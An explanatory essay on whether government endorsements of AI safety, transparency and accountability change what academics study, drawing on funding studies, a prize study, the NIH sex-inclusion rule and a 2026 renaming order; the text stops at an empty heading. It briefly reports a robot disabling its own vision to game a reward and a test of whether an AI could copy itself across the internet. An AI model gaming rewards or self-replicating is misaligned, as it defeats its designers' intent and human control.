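# Official endorsement of AI safety, transparency and accountability as a way to steer academic research

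## How a government statement can reach a researcher's choice of topic

Governments shape academic research mainly by funding it, and to a lesser degree by publicly declaring which topics they think are important. An official endorsement is a public statement by a government or one of its agencies that a research topic matters, with or without funding. Since 2016, several governments have endorsed research on the safety, transparency and accountability of artificial intelligence (AI). One purpose of an endorsement is to draw university researchers towards work that companies have little reason to fund. The National Science and Technology Council coordinates science policy across the US government. In *The National Artificial Intelligence Research and Development Strategic Plan* (2016), it expected industry to underinvest in some important areas of AI research because the results are public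 goods, which benefit people who did not pay for them.

### What the research consists of

Safety research aims to prevent AI systems from causing harm their designers did not intend. A second document from the same month, the National Science and Technology Council's *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence* (2016), borrowed an example from a technical paper published that year. If engineers reward a cleaning robot whenever it sees no mess, the robot might disable its own vision to earn the reward. The research problem is to find a reward, or a way of supervising the robot, that it cannot cheat.

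Transparency research aims to let people find out why an AI system gave a particular answer. A doctor needs reasons before acting on a computer's diagnosis, but deep learning, the method behind most current AI, does not supply them by itself. People can follow the reasoning of older methods such as decision trees, which work through a series of simple questions, but these methods are generally less accurate. Much of the technical work on transparency is called interpretability, meaning research that makes the inner workings and behaviour of AI systems understandable to people.

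Accountability researchers look for ways outsiders can check a system's decisions and hold someone responsible for them. One method is black-box testing, in which a tester feeds a system invented cases and checks the output. With software that screens job applicants, a tester can submit two fictional applicants who differ only in sex and see whether their scores differ.

Safety, transparency and accountability overlap. The National Science and Technology Council's 2016 research plan lists transparency twice, once with accountability under ethics and once under safety. Safety is also a broad term. The National Science Foundation (NSF), a main US funder of university computer science, announced $10.9 million for eleven projects on safe AI, ranging from power grids and self-driving cars to chatbots. Britain's AI Security Institute, a government research body, defines the field more narrowly.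 Its *Our Research Agenda* concentrates on risks that could cause severe and widespread harm or threaten national security, such as cyberattacks, crime and systems that escape human control. One of the institute's tests uses 50 tasks to check whether an AI system could copy itself across the internet. If a minister endorses "AI safety" with that sort of work in mind but gives no further detail, researchers may well study power grids instead.

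### The main endorsements

- **October 2016.** The White House published the two documents above. The research plan contains the sentence that "researchers must develop systems that are transparent".
- **April 2019.** An expert group appointed by the European Commission issued ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI. Safety, transparency and accountability are among its seven requirements.
- **May 2019.** The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, adopted AI principles that cover all three and recommend public investment in AI research.
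- **May 2023.** The Executive Office of the President, in *National Artificial Intelligence Research and Development Strategic Plan 2023 Update* (2023), renewed the American plan and kept AI safety among its priorities.
- **October 2023.** President Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on safe, secure and trustworthy AI, which President Trump later rescinded.
- **November 2023.** Twenty-eight countries and the European Union agreed the Bletchley Declaration at a summit in England, and promised support for an international network of research on the safety of the most advanced AI.
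- **July 2025.** The U.S. federal government, in *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), called for investment in interpretability, control and robustness, on the ground that "the inner workings of frontier AI systems are poorly understood".

The European guidelines are written mostly for people who build and deploy AI, and might give a professor no reason to change projects. The American plans and the Bletchley Declaration deal with research directly. The texts also give different reasons. In 2016 the Council wrote about ethics and public goods, while the 2025 plan argues for interpretability on the grounds that AI is used in defence and national security.

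### How academics choose topics, and who pays

Academics usually choose a topic by balancing curiosity, skill and career prospects. Curiosity matters a good deal, since people who wanted only money would mostly have left for industry. Skill matters too, because someone with ten years' experience in computer vision can write a good vision paper within a month but may need two years to write a good one on anything else. Economists call the time, skill and reputation a researcher loses by moving to a new topic the switching cost. Career prospects depend on which topics win grants, which papers the leading journals and conferences accept, and which specialities universities are hiring in. Younger researchers feel these pressures most, because they need the next job.

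Public grants affect a researcher's choice of topic in two main ways. For a researcher-initiated grant, the applicant chooses the topic and competes against everyone else in a broad field such as computer science. In a directed call, the funder names the topic, sets aside a sum and invites proposals only on that topic. The later steps are similar. Applicants describe what they would do, with whom and at what cost, other researchers in the field judge the proposals (peer review), and agency staff choose among the best-rated until the money runs out. But a directed call lets the government influence the topic before anyone writes a proposal, whereas in the open competition an endorsement works only if applicants or reviewers choose to act on it.

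Companies and foundations may also influence what researchers study. Abdalla and Abdalla (2021), in *The Grey Hoodie Project*, compared the technology industry's funding of universities with the tobacco industry's, and argued that such money can influence which questions individual scientists ask. Amazon, for instance, co-sponsored a $20 million programme on fairness in AI with the NSF. They also found that all but one of the ethics and fairness workshops held between 2015 and 2019 at NeurIPS, the leading machine-learning conference, had an organiser with current or recent ties to a large technology company. These ties do not show that any particular researcher dropped one topic for another, and Abdalla and Abdalla say outright that they cannot prove intent. Philanthropists also fund this research: the NSF ran its safety competition in partnership with Open Philanthropy and Good Ventures,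 two linked private funders. The government is therefore only one of several parties that might have prompted a safety paper published after an endorsement.

### From statement to paper

The steps from a government statement to a published paper are a budget line, the text of a funding call, a proposal, peer review, an award and hiring people to do the work. The statement's intention can get lost at any step. American policy on interpretability since 2025 is a good example of the early steps.

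A government statement can fail to influence research because most endorsements are not binding. The National Science and Technology Council wrote that its 2016 plan "does not define specific research agendas for individual Federal agencies", and left each agency to pursue the objectives as its own mission and budget allowed. The companion report was even less directive. Its recommendation on research funding calls for more basic and long-term AI research but does not single out safety. Its recommendation on "AI safety engineering" is addressed to professionals and their societies, and does not name an agency or a funding amount.

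The U.S. federal government was more definite in its Action Plan of July 2025, which proposed a programme on interpretability, control and robustness under DARPA, the military's advanced research agency, in collaboration with the NSF and a government AI testing centre. It also promised these topics priority in a forthcoming national plan for AI research. According to the Wilson Center's *America's AI Action Plan After One Year*, the president's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, summarised the Action Plan for Congress half a year later as three priorities: removing barriers to innovation, securing energy and exporting American technology. In August 2026, *The US critical tech list has crypto, not open-weight AI* (Stan, 2026) reported that Kratsios's office still had to deliver an AI plan.

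The White House sets budget priorities for research in an annual memorandum, separate from documents such as its *National Security Science and Technology Strategy* (2026), which gives agencies guidance on organising research for national security. Boston University, in *Federal Government Releases Fiscal Year 2027 Research Priorities* (2025), described the memorandum to its staff as a forecast of what agencies will ask for in the president's next budget request. Interpretability did well at first, when Vought and Kratsios (2025), in *Fiscal Year (FY) 2027 Administration Research and Development Budget Priorities*, listed "the interpretability, controllability, and steerability of AI systems" among their areas of emphasis.

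But funding for a topic on the list still depends on a budget whose size other people decide. The Atlantic Council's *How will Trump's new science strategy change US research?* pointed out that the president's request for that same fiscal year would cut the NSF's budget by more than half. Under a budget like that, a topic can keep its rank and still receive less money than before. Congress makes the final decision, and may give more than a president requests or less than it has itself authorised. The Atlantic Council's *AI innovation* noted that Congress gave the NSF and two other science agencies well below the amounts it had authorised in a 2022 law, and that federal spending on AI research had levelled out at about $3.3 billion a year.

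Government funding for AI does not necessarily fund work on making AI safe. In July 2026 the U.S. government pledged $5 billion for the use of AI in scientific research (Kovac, 2026, *U.S. pledges $5 billion to boost AI in government-backed scientific research*), even though its senior science adviser expected overall federal research funding to fall in 2027. The next budget memorandum, *Ushering in a New Golden Age of American Innovation* (Kratsios and Vought, 2026), made AI as a tool for discovery a central priority. It also asked agencies to follow its guidance "as appropriate", which leaves them considerable discretion.

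If the money arrives, agency staff must write a call for proposals that admits the researchers they want and excludes the rest. The NSF asked for work on "safe learning-enabled systems", a phrase that fits nearly any machine containing a learning algorithm. Going by the published summaries, only two of the eleven winning projects deal chiefly with generative AI, which produces text or images. Most of the others belong to robotics, control engineering and learning theory. That range suits a funder that wants breadth, but one worried mainly about chatbots would have needed a narrower call and risked getting few applicants.

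At the next stage, applicants have their own interests and may relabel their work, describing unchanged research in the funder's new vocabulary. This need not be dishonest. An engineer who has studied the stability of power grids for years can truthfully call the work AI safety once a learning algorithm helps to run the grid. The funder cannot easily tell from the proposal whether the engineer would have done the same research anyway.

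Reviewers then apply the standards of their discipline. They ask whether the method is sound and whether the applicant has done similar work before. The second question puts newcomers at a disadvantage, though they are the people an endorsement is supposed to attract. In a young field, the few qualified reviewers may also be applying for the same money.

The US budget office has proposed rules that, according to the Atlantic Council, would have senior political appointees review every proposal before a funding decision and let agencies terminate awards that no longer served "agency priorities". Such rules would tie grants more closely to whatever the government has most recently endorsed. They would also make an endorsed topic riskier to take up, since a later government could cut off a project's funding partway through.

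An award pays largely for people. The NSF's eleven projects received an average of about $1 million each, enough for a few doctoral students over several years and some of the professors' time. Professors have to recruit and keep those students, and the National Science and Technology Council had already observed in 2016 that industrial salaries for skilled AI researchers were growing faster than academic ones. Governments compete for the same staff. The AI Security Institute has hired experts from academic as well as industrial laboratories, so official interest in a topic can draw researchers away from the universities it was meant to encourage. Computing power is another constraint, and the Atlantic Council listed universities' shortage of technical resources as one result of limited funding.

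The last step is the paper. A grant, unlike a contract, seldom obliges anyone to deliver a particular result, and a good student will follow the most promising finding even if it leads away from the proposal. A student hired a year after the call may publish the main results three or four years after that, by which time the AI systems in question may be long out of use. The losses compound over the seven steps from statement to paper. If each step preserved four-fifths of the original intention (an invented figure, and probably a generous one), only about a fifth would remain in the paper.

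Some researchers may respond to an endorsement before it affects their funding, because it is also a signal about future money, jobs and esteem. Officials know they are sending this signal. The director of the NSF said that the agency's commitment to AI safety "sends a clear message to the AI research community", and the AI Security Institute publishes its agenda partly "to galvanise other research bodies" and to motivate other funders. A doctoral student can choose a thesis topic because of such a message, without a directed call or a review panel, if they have some confidence that the government will still care about the subject when the thesis is done.

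## What a statement does when no money comes with it

### The researcher's decision

A student who picks a thesis topic because a minister praised it is betting that the praise will lead to grants, to posts, or at least to a field that takes the subject seriously. An established researcher who changes topic makes the same bet with more to lose. It is a good bet if

*p* × *G* + *E* + *N* > *K* + *V*

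The left side is what the new topic offers. *G* is the value of a grant on that topic, including any post it leads to, and *p* is the chance of winning one. *E* is colleagues' esteem for the work. *N* is the benefit of having others on the topic who can review a paper competently, cite it and perhaps hire its author. On the right side, *K* is the switching cost and *V* is what the researcher would gain over the same years by staying with the current topic.

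A statement without money creates no grants and does not make a new subject easier to learn, so *G*, *K* and *V* stay the same, but it can change the rest. Researchers may read it as a forecast of budgets, which raises *p*. It can also make a topic more respectable. A student whose supervisor thinks of AI safety as science fiction can point to the Bletchley Declaration. Finally, it can persuade researchers that others are about to move. Everyone in a field hears a public statement at about the same time and knows that the others have heard it too, so people who would move only if others did may all move at once. A funder who called each researcher privately with the same message would not get this effect.

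This example uses invented numbers, measured in months of work. A grant on the new topic is worth 60 months, and staying on the current topic is worth 20 to everyone. Three researchers differ only in the work they would lose by switching, which is 5 months for a doctoral student, 12 for a lecturer and 30 for a professor with a large laboratory. The new topic therefore has to be worth more than 25 months for the student to switch, more than 32 for the lecturer and more than 50 for the professor.

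| | Before the statement | After, if researchers believe it | After, if they half believe it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of a grant | 20% | 30% | 25% |
| Chance × value of the grant | 12 | 18 | 15 |
| Esteem | 6 | 8 | 8 |
| Company of others | 6 | 8 | 8 |
| Total | 24 | 34 | 31 |
| Who moves | nobody | student and lecturer | student |

The lecturer moves because the small changes add up. If the statement had raised only the chance of a grant, the total would have been 30 and the lecturer would have stayed. The professor stays in every case, and a speech seems very unlikely to change that.

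A statement can also leave researchers worse off. If the money never comes and newcomers double the number of applicants for the few existing grants, the chance of a grant falls from 20% to 10%, the total falls to 22, and even the student would have done better to stay. Researchers who have been through this once will presumably believe the next statement less.

### What happens to a topic after a prize

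Governments rarely endorse a topic without funding it, so most of the evidence on signals without money comes from elsewhere. The largest study concerns scientific prizes. A prize recognises one person for work already done, and any money goes to the winner rather than the field, but the whole discipline hears about it.

Jin, Ma and Uzzi (2021), in *Scientific prizes and the extraordinary growth of scientific topics*, followed 11,539 topics in 19 disciplines. Each was linked to one of 405 prizes, conferred between 1970 and 2007, because the winner had published ten or more papers on it. Committees tend to give prizes in fields that are already booming, so the researchers compared each prizewinning topic with five others in the same discipline that had grown at the same pace in each of the ten years before the prize. They matched the topics on six measures: papers, citations, citations of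 the topic's leading scientists, and the numbers of scientists who stayed, new entrants, and stars (the most-cited 5% of the discipline).

The two groups of topics began to diverge the year after the prize. Ten years after it, the prizewinning topics had 40% more papers and 33% more citations than the matched topics, and had gained 37% more entrants and 47% more star scientists. Nearly half the entrants were beginners, who had little to give up, like the student in the example above.

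Jin and colleagues then checked whether grants explained the growth. They could trace funding from the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of medical research, for 2,853 of the topics. That funding was about the same before and after the prize, yet the topics still outgrew their matches. This is the most useful part of the study for anyone who can endorse research but not fund it, though it covers only one funder. It also fits earlier work cited by Jin and colleagues, which found that even grant money only weakly induced scientists to change direction.

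The strongest predictor of growth after a prize was how recently the winner had taken up the topic, followed by whether the prize was specific to one discipline and then whether it came with money. For citations, a one-standard-deviation increase in recency went with a 14.6% increase in the growth gap, compared with 5.3% for a discipline-specific prize and 1.9% for one with money. Uzzi's explanation, in Physics World's *Scientific fields that are awarded prizes see subsequent research boon, finds study*, is that a prize for recent research makes people expect a boom, and this expectation corresponds to *N* in the inequality.

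Jin and colleagues describe their results as non-causal, so they do not prove that prizes make topics grow. Committee members know things that do not show up in ten years of publication counts, for example that a new technique has just started to work. If they favour topics that are about to grow, those topics would have grown without the prize. Prizewinning topics outgrew their matches on average, but four in ten did not. The average result goes against the argument, made by some scholars, that a prize puts people off a topic by suggesting that the best work on it is over.

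More basically, a prize committee, which consists largely of scientists, rewards something that worked, whereas a government usually endorses a topic because too few people work on it. A prize is therefore evidence that a topic yields good results. A minister can't provide that evidence but, unlike a prize committee, can hint at future budgets. The study therefore gives some hope that a statement could attract researchers through esteem and the prospect of company in the field, but it has little bearing on whether they believe a government's hints about money. An official who wants some of a prize's effect could cite a specific recent result in the statement and have a respected figure in machine learning present it.

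### A rule about male and female animals

Public funders can also send a signal by changing what they ask of everyone they already fund, as the NIH did in 2016. Scientists had mostly used male animals in laboratory experiments, even though some diseases and drugs affect the sexes differently, according to Undark's *The Future of Sex as a Biological Variable in Health Research* (2026). The new rule required researchers with NIH money to consider sex when they designed, analysed and reported preclinical studies, which are mostly experiments on animals and cells. The NIH added training courses and some supplementary funding. *Reporting and misreporting of sex differences in the biological sciences* points out that the rule did not explicitly require anyone to compare males with females.

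*A 10-year follow-up study of sex inclusion in the biological sciences* (Woitowich, Beery and Woodruff, 2020) compared papers published in 34 journals in 2019 with a similar survey of papers from 2009. The share of studies that included both sexes, which was the easier change to make, had risen across all nine disciplines. The share that analysed results by sex had not changed in eight of the nine. Most of the studies that still used one sex gave no reason for it.

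A laboratory can include both sexes by ordering some female mice. To find out whether a drug works differently in the two sexes, it needs enough animals of each sex and a statistical test of the difference. *An analysis of neuroscience and psychiatry papers published from 2009 and 2019* describes an intermediate option, entering sex as a covariate, which removes its influence from the result and so doesn't show what that influence is. *The male default prevails in biomedical research* reports that just over half of the neuroscience and psychiatry studies from 2019 included both sexes, and only about 5% treated sex as something to investigate.

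The problem persisted over time. A review of 574 NIH-funded studies published between 2017 and 2024 found that fewer than half analyzed sex differences (Eglovitch, 2026, *Fewer than half of NIH-funded studies analyze sex differences*). Meanwhile, the vocabulary has become popular. Olivier, Brown and colleagues (2026), in *Claims of sex-dependent effects in the behavioral and brain sciences*, examined 200 recent papers whose titles claimed that an effect depended on sex or gender. Fewer than a quarter presented statistical evidence consistent with the claim. A funder who judged the rule by searching titles for the right words would therefore have greatly overestimated its success.

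The NIH rule is a poor test of what a government statement does. It was a condition of receiving money, which gives it more force than a speech. It also concerned how scientists do an experiment, so a cancer researcher could comply with almost no effort and keep studying cancer. Canada's health research funder and various journals were pressing for the same change, so a before-and-after comparison cannot separate their influence from the NIH's.

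The closest thing to a control group comes from diabetes research. *Consideration of sex as a biological variable in diabetes research* compares papers that declared NIH funding with papers that did not, and the NIH-funded papers did not score significantly higher on their treatment of sex. This is only weak evidence against the rule, because the difference narrowly missed the usual threshold for significance. Funders in many other countries had also adopted similar policies, so the comparison papers were not free of funder pressure either.

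Still, the pattern is discouraging. A funder with real power over its grantees got the easily visible part of the change, but much less of the part that takes thought. The equivalent in AI would be a robotics paper with a new paragraph on safety and the same experiments as before. In machine learning, the NeurIPS conference tried something similar in 2020, when it required every paper to include a statement of its broader impact. *AI Ethics Statements*, by Ashurst, Hine and colleagues, recounts that the conference replaced the requirement with a checklist a year later. One year was too short to affect most authors' choice of topic, because they had presumably begun their research before they heard of the requirement.

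### The order to say "super intelligence"

On September 29, 2026, President Trump signed Executive Order 14434, which changed the US government's word for AI and almost nothing else. It requires federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" and "SI" in place of "Artificial Intelligence" and "AI" in letters, websites, reports and policy documents. The new term has the same definition that US law already gives to artificial intelligence, according to the full text in Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order ‘inaugurating era of Super Intelligence’*. Agencies do not have to change grants, contracts or regulations issued earlier. Kratsios, the president's science adviser, had 60 days to propose a new legal definition for Congress to consider.

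Trump objected to "artificial" because he thought it makes the technology "sound fake", according to MeriTalk, a news site on government technology. Stanciuc (2026) noted in *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’* that the order cites no consultation. However, Trump had asked his social media followers to choose between "super" and "superior", and 65% of more than 50,000 votes went to "super".

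AI researchers already used "superintelligence" for a system that surpasses the best human minds in virtually every field. The legal definition of "super intelligence", however, covers any machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions towards goals that people have set, so it includes email spam filters.

Agencies complied in different ways. On 23 October, the NIH published *USG Policy for the use of Super Intelligence* (2026), a notice that copies the legal definition but replaces "artificial" with "[Super]". The NSF also applied the term to its past work, stating on its *Super Intelligence* page that it has invested in super intelligence research since the early 1960s. A link on that page labelled "Find funding in SI" runs a search for "artificial intelligence".

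The new term also appears in funding programmes. The Presidential AI Challenge, a competition for schoolchildren, was renamed the Presidential SI Challenge in October. MeriTalk's *NSF Offers Up to $100K in Funding for Presidential AI Challenge* (2026) described supplements of up to $100,000 for teams that already held certain NSF education awards. The NSF has also announced a forthcoming competition for "Super Intelligence-Native Instruments", laboratory equipment that will join a network of automated laboratories, and expects to spend up to $75 million on it over five years, according to *NSF Launches Major STEM Initiatives*. The term is in the title of this directed call, so applicants will have to decide how to respond to it.

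In *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*, published in Newsweek on 6 December, Giella (2026) reported that officials had mostly complied, but that several agencies were using both terms. A State Department page described an initiative as its "flagship effort on Super Intelligence" and then used "AI" four times further down. The Department of Energy announced awards to advance super intelligence for science, but six of the twelve Office of Science projects on its list had "AI" in their names. One of them, AI-extended Interfacial Separations (AXIS), would lose its acronym under the new rule. California's governor ordered state agencies to keep using "artificial intelligence", and Ted Lieu, a Democratic member of Congress from California, expected Congress to do the same.

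All of this is evidence about officials. It shows that an agency can rename sixty years of research within weeks, and that even a direct order from the president produces uneven results among people who work for him. The Energy projects are weak evidence about researchers, because the teams probably chose those names before the order existed. In remarks collected in The Week's *‘Artificial’ or ‘super’?*, Pedro Domingos, a computer scientist at the University of Washington, called the term "just marketing", and Simon Coghlan, who lectures on digital ethics in Melbourne, doubted that it would stick. These remarks don't show whether academics will use the term in their next grant applications.

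The order also cannot show whether an endorsement changes what researchers study, because it does not endorse any topic. It contains nothing on safety, transparency or accountability and does not rank one line of research above another.

The executive order renaming AI "Super Intelligence" (SI) could become a good measure of how readily academics relabel their work. Relabelled work is usually hard to spot because the words and the incentives change together. Here the definition stayed the same and the order brought no money, so a researcher who starts to write "SI" has almost certainly changed only the word. An analyst could compare the summaries of new federal grants with conference papers by the same researchers. If the summaries say "SI" and the papers say "AI", the difference would indicate how readily academics adopt a funder's language when they have no scientific reason to. *Executive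 Order Rebrands AI As "Super Intelligence"*, an article by lawyers on Mondaq, predicts that the term will spread to funding solicitations, so the data should arrive during 2027. One flaw in the measure is that Trump has called people who still say "artificial intelligence" "the enemy", so applicants may adopt the new term out of caution when they would have ignored a milder request.

### Whether researchers have to care

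The NIH's experience suggests that people can follow an instruction without adopting its purpose. Seth Baum, a researcher on catastrophic risks, had based an argument about AI on this possibility in *On the promotion of safe and socially beneficial artificial intelligence* (2017). He distinguished two ways to get AI developers to choose safer designs. Extrinsic measures are constraints and incentives imposed from outside, such as regulations. Intrinsic measures make developers want the safer design for its own sake.

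Baum argues that whether an outside rule works depends on people's own motives. Such a rule generally presupposes that people would rather not comply, so someone has to monitor them and punish those who cheat. How much monitoring it takes depends on how people feel about the rule. Laws that make dog owners clean up after their dogs need hardly any enforcement, because most owners agree with them. A rule can also backfire. Some people believe that a constitutional ban on flag burning would lead to more burnt flags, because people would burn them to protest against the ban. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) summarises the danger for AI as researchers looking for ways around regulations they resent.

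Baum therefore recommended trying to influence the research community's norms through messengers researchers respect and framing that appeals to them. The review lists some of the more concrete ideas, such as holding conferences for researchers who openly promote safe AI. Another is to ask researchers to declare publicly that they care about safety and remind them when they fall short, in the hope that the discomfort of inconsistency will bring their beliefs into line with their words.

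The argument is plausible, but the evidence for it is thin. Baum acknowledged that little earlier research existed on promoting beneficial AI and drew on other fields, such as environmental protection. The flag example is a guess about a law that does not exist. Baum also wrote about how developers design systems, whereas a professor who dislikes an official priority can simply carry on with the old topic. In academic research, relabelling old work to fit the priority is a more likely failure than open defiance.

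Plenty of useful research comes from people who wanted the grant. A mathematician who does not care about AI safety can still prove a theorem that makes a system safer. Motive matters mostly when the funder cannot check the result. If an engineer claims that a robot will stay within certain limits, others can test the robot. But if a laboratory reports that it has "improved understanding" of a language model, outsiders may be unable to tell whether the team tried hard or did the minimum, so it helps a great deal if the team wanted to know the answer. Much of the research on transparency is still hard to check in this way. People can also come to care about a subject after working on it for a few years, whatever their reason for starting.

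On Baum's account, one advantage of a statement without funding is that it gives researchers little to resent or game, because it carries no threat or payment. Those who respond to it are likely to be those who already half wanted to. Its weakness is that researchers who distrust a government may trust a topic less once that government has praised it.

The NIH rule may eventually show whether researchers keep up a practice once outside pressure ends. An executive order of January 2025 on the recognition of two sexes disrupted the policy, and The Transmitter's *NIH appears to archive policy requiring female animals in studies* reported that the agency later seemed to have shelved it. One scientist hoped that colleagues would continue to include both sexes anyway. If they do, the rule will have achieved more in its ten years, despite imperfect compliance, than the surveys suggest.

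### A broad term or a precise question

Whoever drafts an endorsement has to decide how narrow to make it. It can be as broad as "AI safety" or as narrow as a single question, such as whether a tester can examine the inner workings of a language model they have not seen before and predict which of its answers will be false.

A broad term appeals to many people and avoids quarrels, including a long-standing one in this field. *Reconciliation Between Factions Focused on Near-Term and Long-Term Artificial Intelligence* (Baum, 2018) describes a split between experts who want attention for the AI of today and those who worry about the AI of the future. Both groups can support "safety", but some of them will consider the question about false answers irrelevant. Officials are also sensible to keep the term broad because they seldom know which question will matter in three years, and researchers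 have a better chance of guessing.

But many of the people in the crowd will only have relabelled their work, which takes no effort and earns them the extra esteem. The statement then raises the number of people who say they work on safety by more than it raises the amount of safety research. It also does less for *N* than one would expect from the headcount. Thirty people who work on the same question will read all of one another's papers, but five hundred who work on "AI safety" in areas as different as power grids and chatbots may have no use for one another's.

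A precise question makes relabelling harder because it gives outsiders something to check. It can also come with a list of what does not count. The NSF did this well in a recent competition on AI for physical systems such as robots. ExecutiveGov's *NSF Opens X-Labs AI for Physical Systems Proposal Call* reported that the agency named the areas it wanted, including swarms and the control of robots modelled on living things, and listed what it would reject. The exclusions included work done only in simulation with no plan to transfer it to the real world, and language models that merely operate off-the-shelf robots. Applicants could therefore see that an existing chatbot project relabelled as robotics would be rejected. The NSF was offering up to $50 million a year for a successful team, but a list of exclusions needs no funding and would fit in a ministerial statement. For the question about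 false answers, the statement might exclude explanations that users find convincing but that nobody has tested against the model's behaviour.

A statement that names a precise question draws a small response. Perhaps a few dozen groups in the world could take up the question immediately, and switching to it is as hard as ever for everyone else. The question may also turn out to be the wrong one, or a company may answer it first.

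Precise wording lasts better through political change. Governments can drop a broad term, as the US government did when it removed "AI safety" from a research agreement, or redefine it overnight, as happened with "super intelligence". A precise question, such as the one about false answers, stays the same whether the funder calls the system AI or SI.

If funding will follow, a minister can endorse "AI safety" in general, because agency staff can narrow the topic later when they write the call for proposals. Without funding there will be no call, so any precision has to be in the statement itself. An adviser would then do better to name three or four questions, with a sentence on what would count as an answer to each, than to declare the whole field important.

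## How much money it takes to change a researcher's topic

A ministry with money for AI safety has to decide how much to offer each researcher. If it offers too little, most applicants will be people who already work on the subject. The right amount depends largely on the switching cost, *K* in the inequality above. Researchers don't publish this figure, but whether they apply when a funder offers money for a particular subject gives some evidence of it.

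In *The Elasticity of Science* (2020), Kyle Myers, an economist at Harvard Business School, estimated the switching cost from decisions of this kind. He studied the NIH, which runs directed calls alongside its researcher-initiated grants. A typical call set aside $2–3 million for a narrow topic, such as treatments for opioid abuse or brain tumours in children.

### What the decision to apply reveals

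NIH staff told Myers that some of the calls answered requests from members of Congress, who often ask for research on a particular disease, and the rest targeted areas of science in which the agency had no active grants. Similar reasons apply to AI safety, since politicians ask for it and officials think too few people work on it. But neglected topics are often ones that scientists like less, so some of the apparent switching cost may be dislike of the topics on offer.

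To measure how far each scientist would have to move, Myers compared the text of the call with the scientist's earlier papers. The comparison used an algorithm developed to find related articles in PubMed, a database of biomedical papers. It scores two documents *a* and *b* by going through every topic *j* and adding up

*Sim*(*a*, *b*) = Σ *w*(*j*, *a*) × *w*(*j*, *b*)

where *w*(*j*, *a*) is the weight of topic *j* in document *a*. The weight is high if the document returns to the topic often and if few other documents mention it. A call and a paper that both keep returning to the dengue virus therefore count as close, while the word "patients" in both adds almost nothing.

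Myers then paired about 140,000 scientists with the calls, which gave 20.2 million pairs. The scientist applied in about one pair in 1,800. If a scientist is as likely to apply to a $3 million call on an unfamiliar topic as to a $1 million call on a familiar one, the extra $2 million makes up for the unfamiliar topic. Myers estimated this trade-off between money and familiarity across all the pairs, comparing each scientist's responses to different calls so that differences in how often scientists apply overall would not distort the estimate.

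A funding call that offers more money also attracts more rivals, which lowers each scientist's chance of winning and makes scientists look less responsive to money than they are. To correct for this, Myers predicted how many rivals each scientist would have expected, based on how similar other scientists' work was to the call. The correction raised the estimated effect of money by about 70%.

Even so, the similarity between a researcher's existing work and the call's topic mattered far more than the money. A one-standard-deviation rise in similarity increased the chance of applying by 17.5 in 10,000, whereas a one-standard-deviation rise in the award increased it by 4.1 in 10,000. According to the American Economic Association's *Nudging science in new directions* (2020), being in the top 1% for similarity had roughly 100 times the effect of being at the 80th percentile. A directed call therefore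 draws its applicants from a small group of researchers whose work is already close to its topic.

### A price of about $4 million

In an article for the London School of Economics, Myers wrote that a scientist would have to expect roughly $4 million to take on a project that differs by 30% from their earlier work.

The amount a researcher can "expect" is the size of the grant multiplied by the chance of winning it, as in *p* × *G* above. A one-in-four chance of $16 million is worth $4 million in expectation. In one part of Myers's data, applicants to directed calls asked for about $1.9 million each and just under half of them won, so their applications were worth about $0.9 million each in expectation. That is less than a quarter of the amount needed for a 30% change.

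A typical call offered less than $4 million in total, so hardly anyone in the data can have expected to receive that much. The figure must be extrapolated from how scientists responded to smaller sums, and it is safer to read it as "several times a normal grant" than as an exact price.

The distances involved are smaller than "30%" suggests. Myers gives the example of a virologist who has just tested a Zika vaccine on rhesus monkeys. One possible next project is a dengue vaccine, tested on the same species. Another, about as far from the Zika work as an average NIH applicant's new project is from their old ones, is a vaccine against the monkey relative of HIV. The gap between the two projects is one standard deviation, and the virologist would need about four times as much expected funding to choose the HIV-like virus over dengue. Most outsiders would say that both projects were on the same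 topic. (The 2018 draft, whose abstract appears in Marginal Revolution's *The elasticity of science* (2018), priced a change of one standard deviation at an extra $1 million a year.)

Changes of 30% are common in Myers's data, even though the NIH's usual grants are much smaller than $4 million. The people who moved probably had their own reasons. Coburn interviewed 21 biomedical scientists for *Why researchers change direction* and found that projects often changed course between the grant and the published paper. Almost all of the scientists mentioned lucky accidents, and several mentioned failed experiments. Some malaria researchers had moved to COVID because their institutions told them to. A scientist whose project has just failed has little to lose by switching, so the $4 million figure applies to someone whose work is going well and who has no particular wish to leave it.

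Larger grants may not help much either. In *Money, Time, and Grant Design*, Myers and Tham (2023) offered professors at major US research universities an imaginary grant of a random amount between $100,000 and $2 million, and asked for the two most important changes it would let them make. Of the 4,175 answers, 61% included enlarging current projects and 33% included work less related to what the professor was doing. Professors offered larger grants were more likely to choose enlargement. Doubling the grant lowered the share choosing less related work by about one percentage point, but this result was not statistically significant after correcting for the number of hypotheses tested.

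One suggested explanation is that a new project needs people who are hard to find, such as a postdoctoral researcher with the right training, so a professor can explore a topic with little money but cannot expand the work quickly. Unlike a directed call, the hypothetical grant did not specify a topic. Still, the result is a reason for caution among funders who hope that larger grants alone will lead professors to try new topics.

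### What the winners did afterwards

Myers also asked whether a directed grant changes what its winner studies. Winners tend to be better scientists than losers, so simply comparing the two groups would mislead. The NIH's procedures made a fairer comparison possible. Panels organised by scientific field score the proposals, but institutes organised largely by disease pay for them. One proposal can therefore be funded while another with the same score is not, because only the first one's institute has money left.

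Myers found that among scientists whose proposals were of equal quality, those who won NIH grants published more than those who didn't, and their papers were closer to the aims of the call for proposals. Both effects faded after four to five years, about when a grant of this kind runs out.

That may be enough if a laboratory can answer the question in four years, but a government that wants a lasting community of safety researchers would have to keep paying. *Snowmass '21 Community Engagement Frontier 6* (2022), in which particle physicists discuss lobbying Congress for funding, makes the same complaint from the recipients' side. It warns that targeted money makes scientists pivot every few years or rephrase what they already do. The physicists have an interest in untargeted money, but Myers's results support at least the claim about pivoting.

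Myers concluded that directed calls attracted more productive scientists, which may more than offset their extra cost. Their awards were about 8% larger than researcher-initiated awards in the same area and period. On average, applicants to directed calls and applicants for researcher-initiated awards had both published about 17 papers as first or last author before applying, but afterwards the first group published 10.3 and the second 9.0.

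A funder of AI research may not get the same bonus. The advantage seems to come from the people and the kinds of science that these particular calls attracted, and a call on AI safety might attract different researchers. "Productive" here also refers to the number of papers, which overstates how much a prolific author adds to the new topic if they return to an old one after four years.

### Applicants who moved without the money

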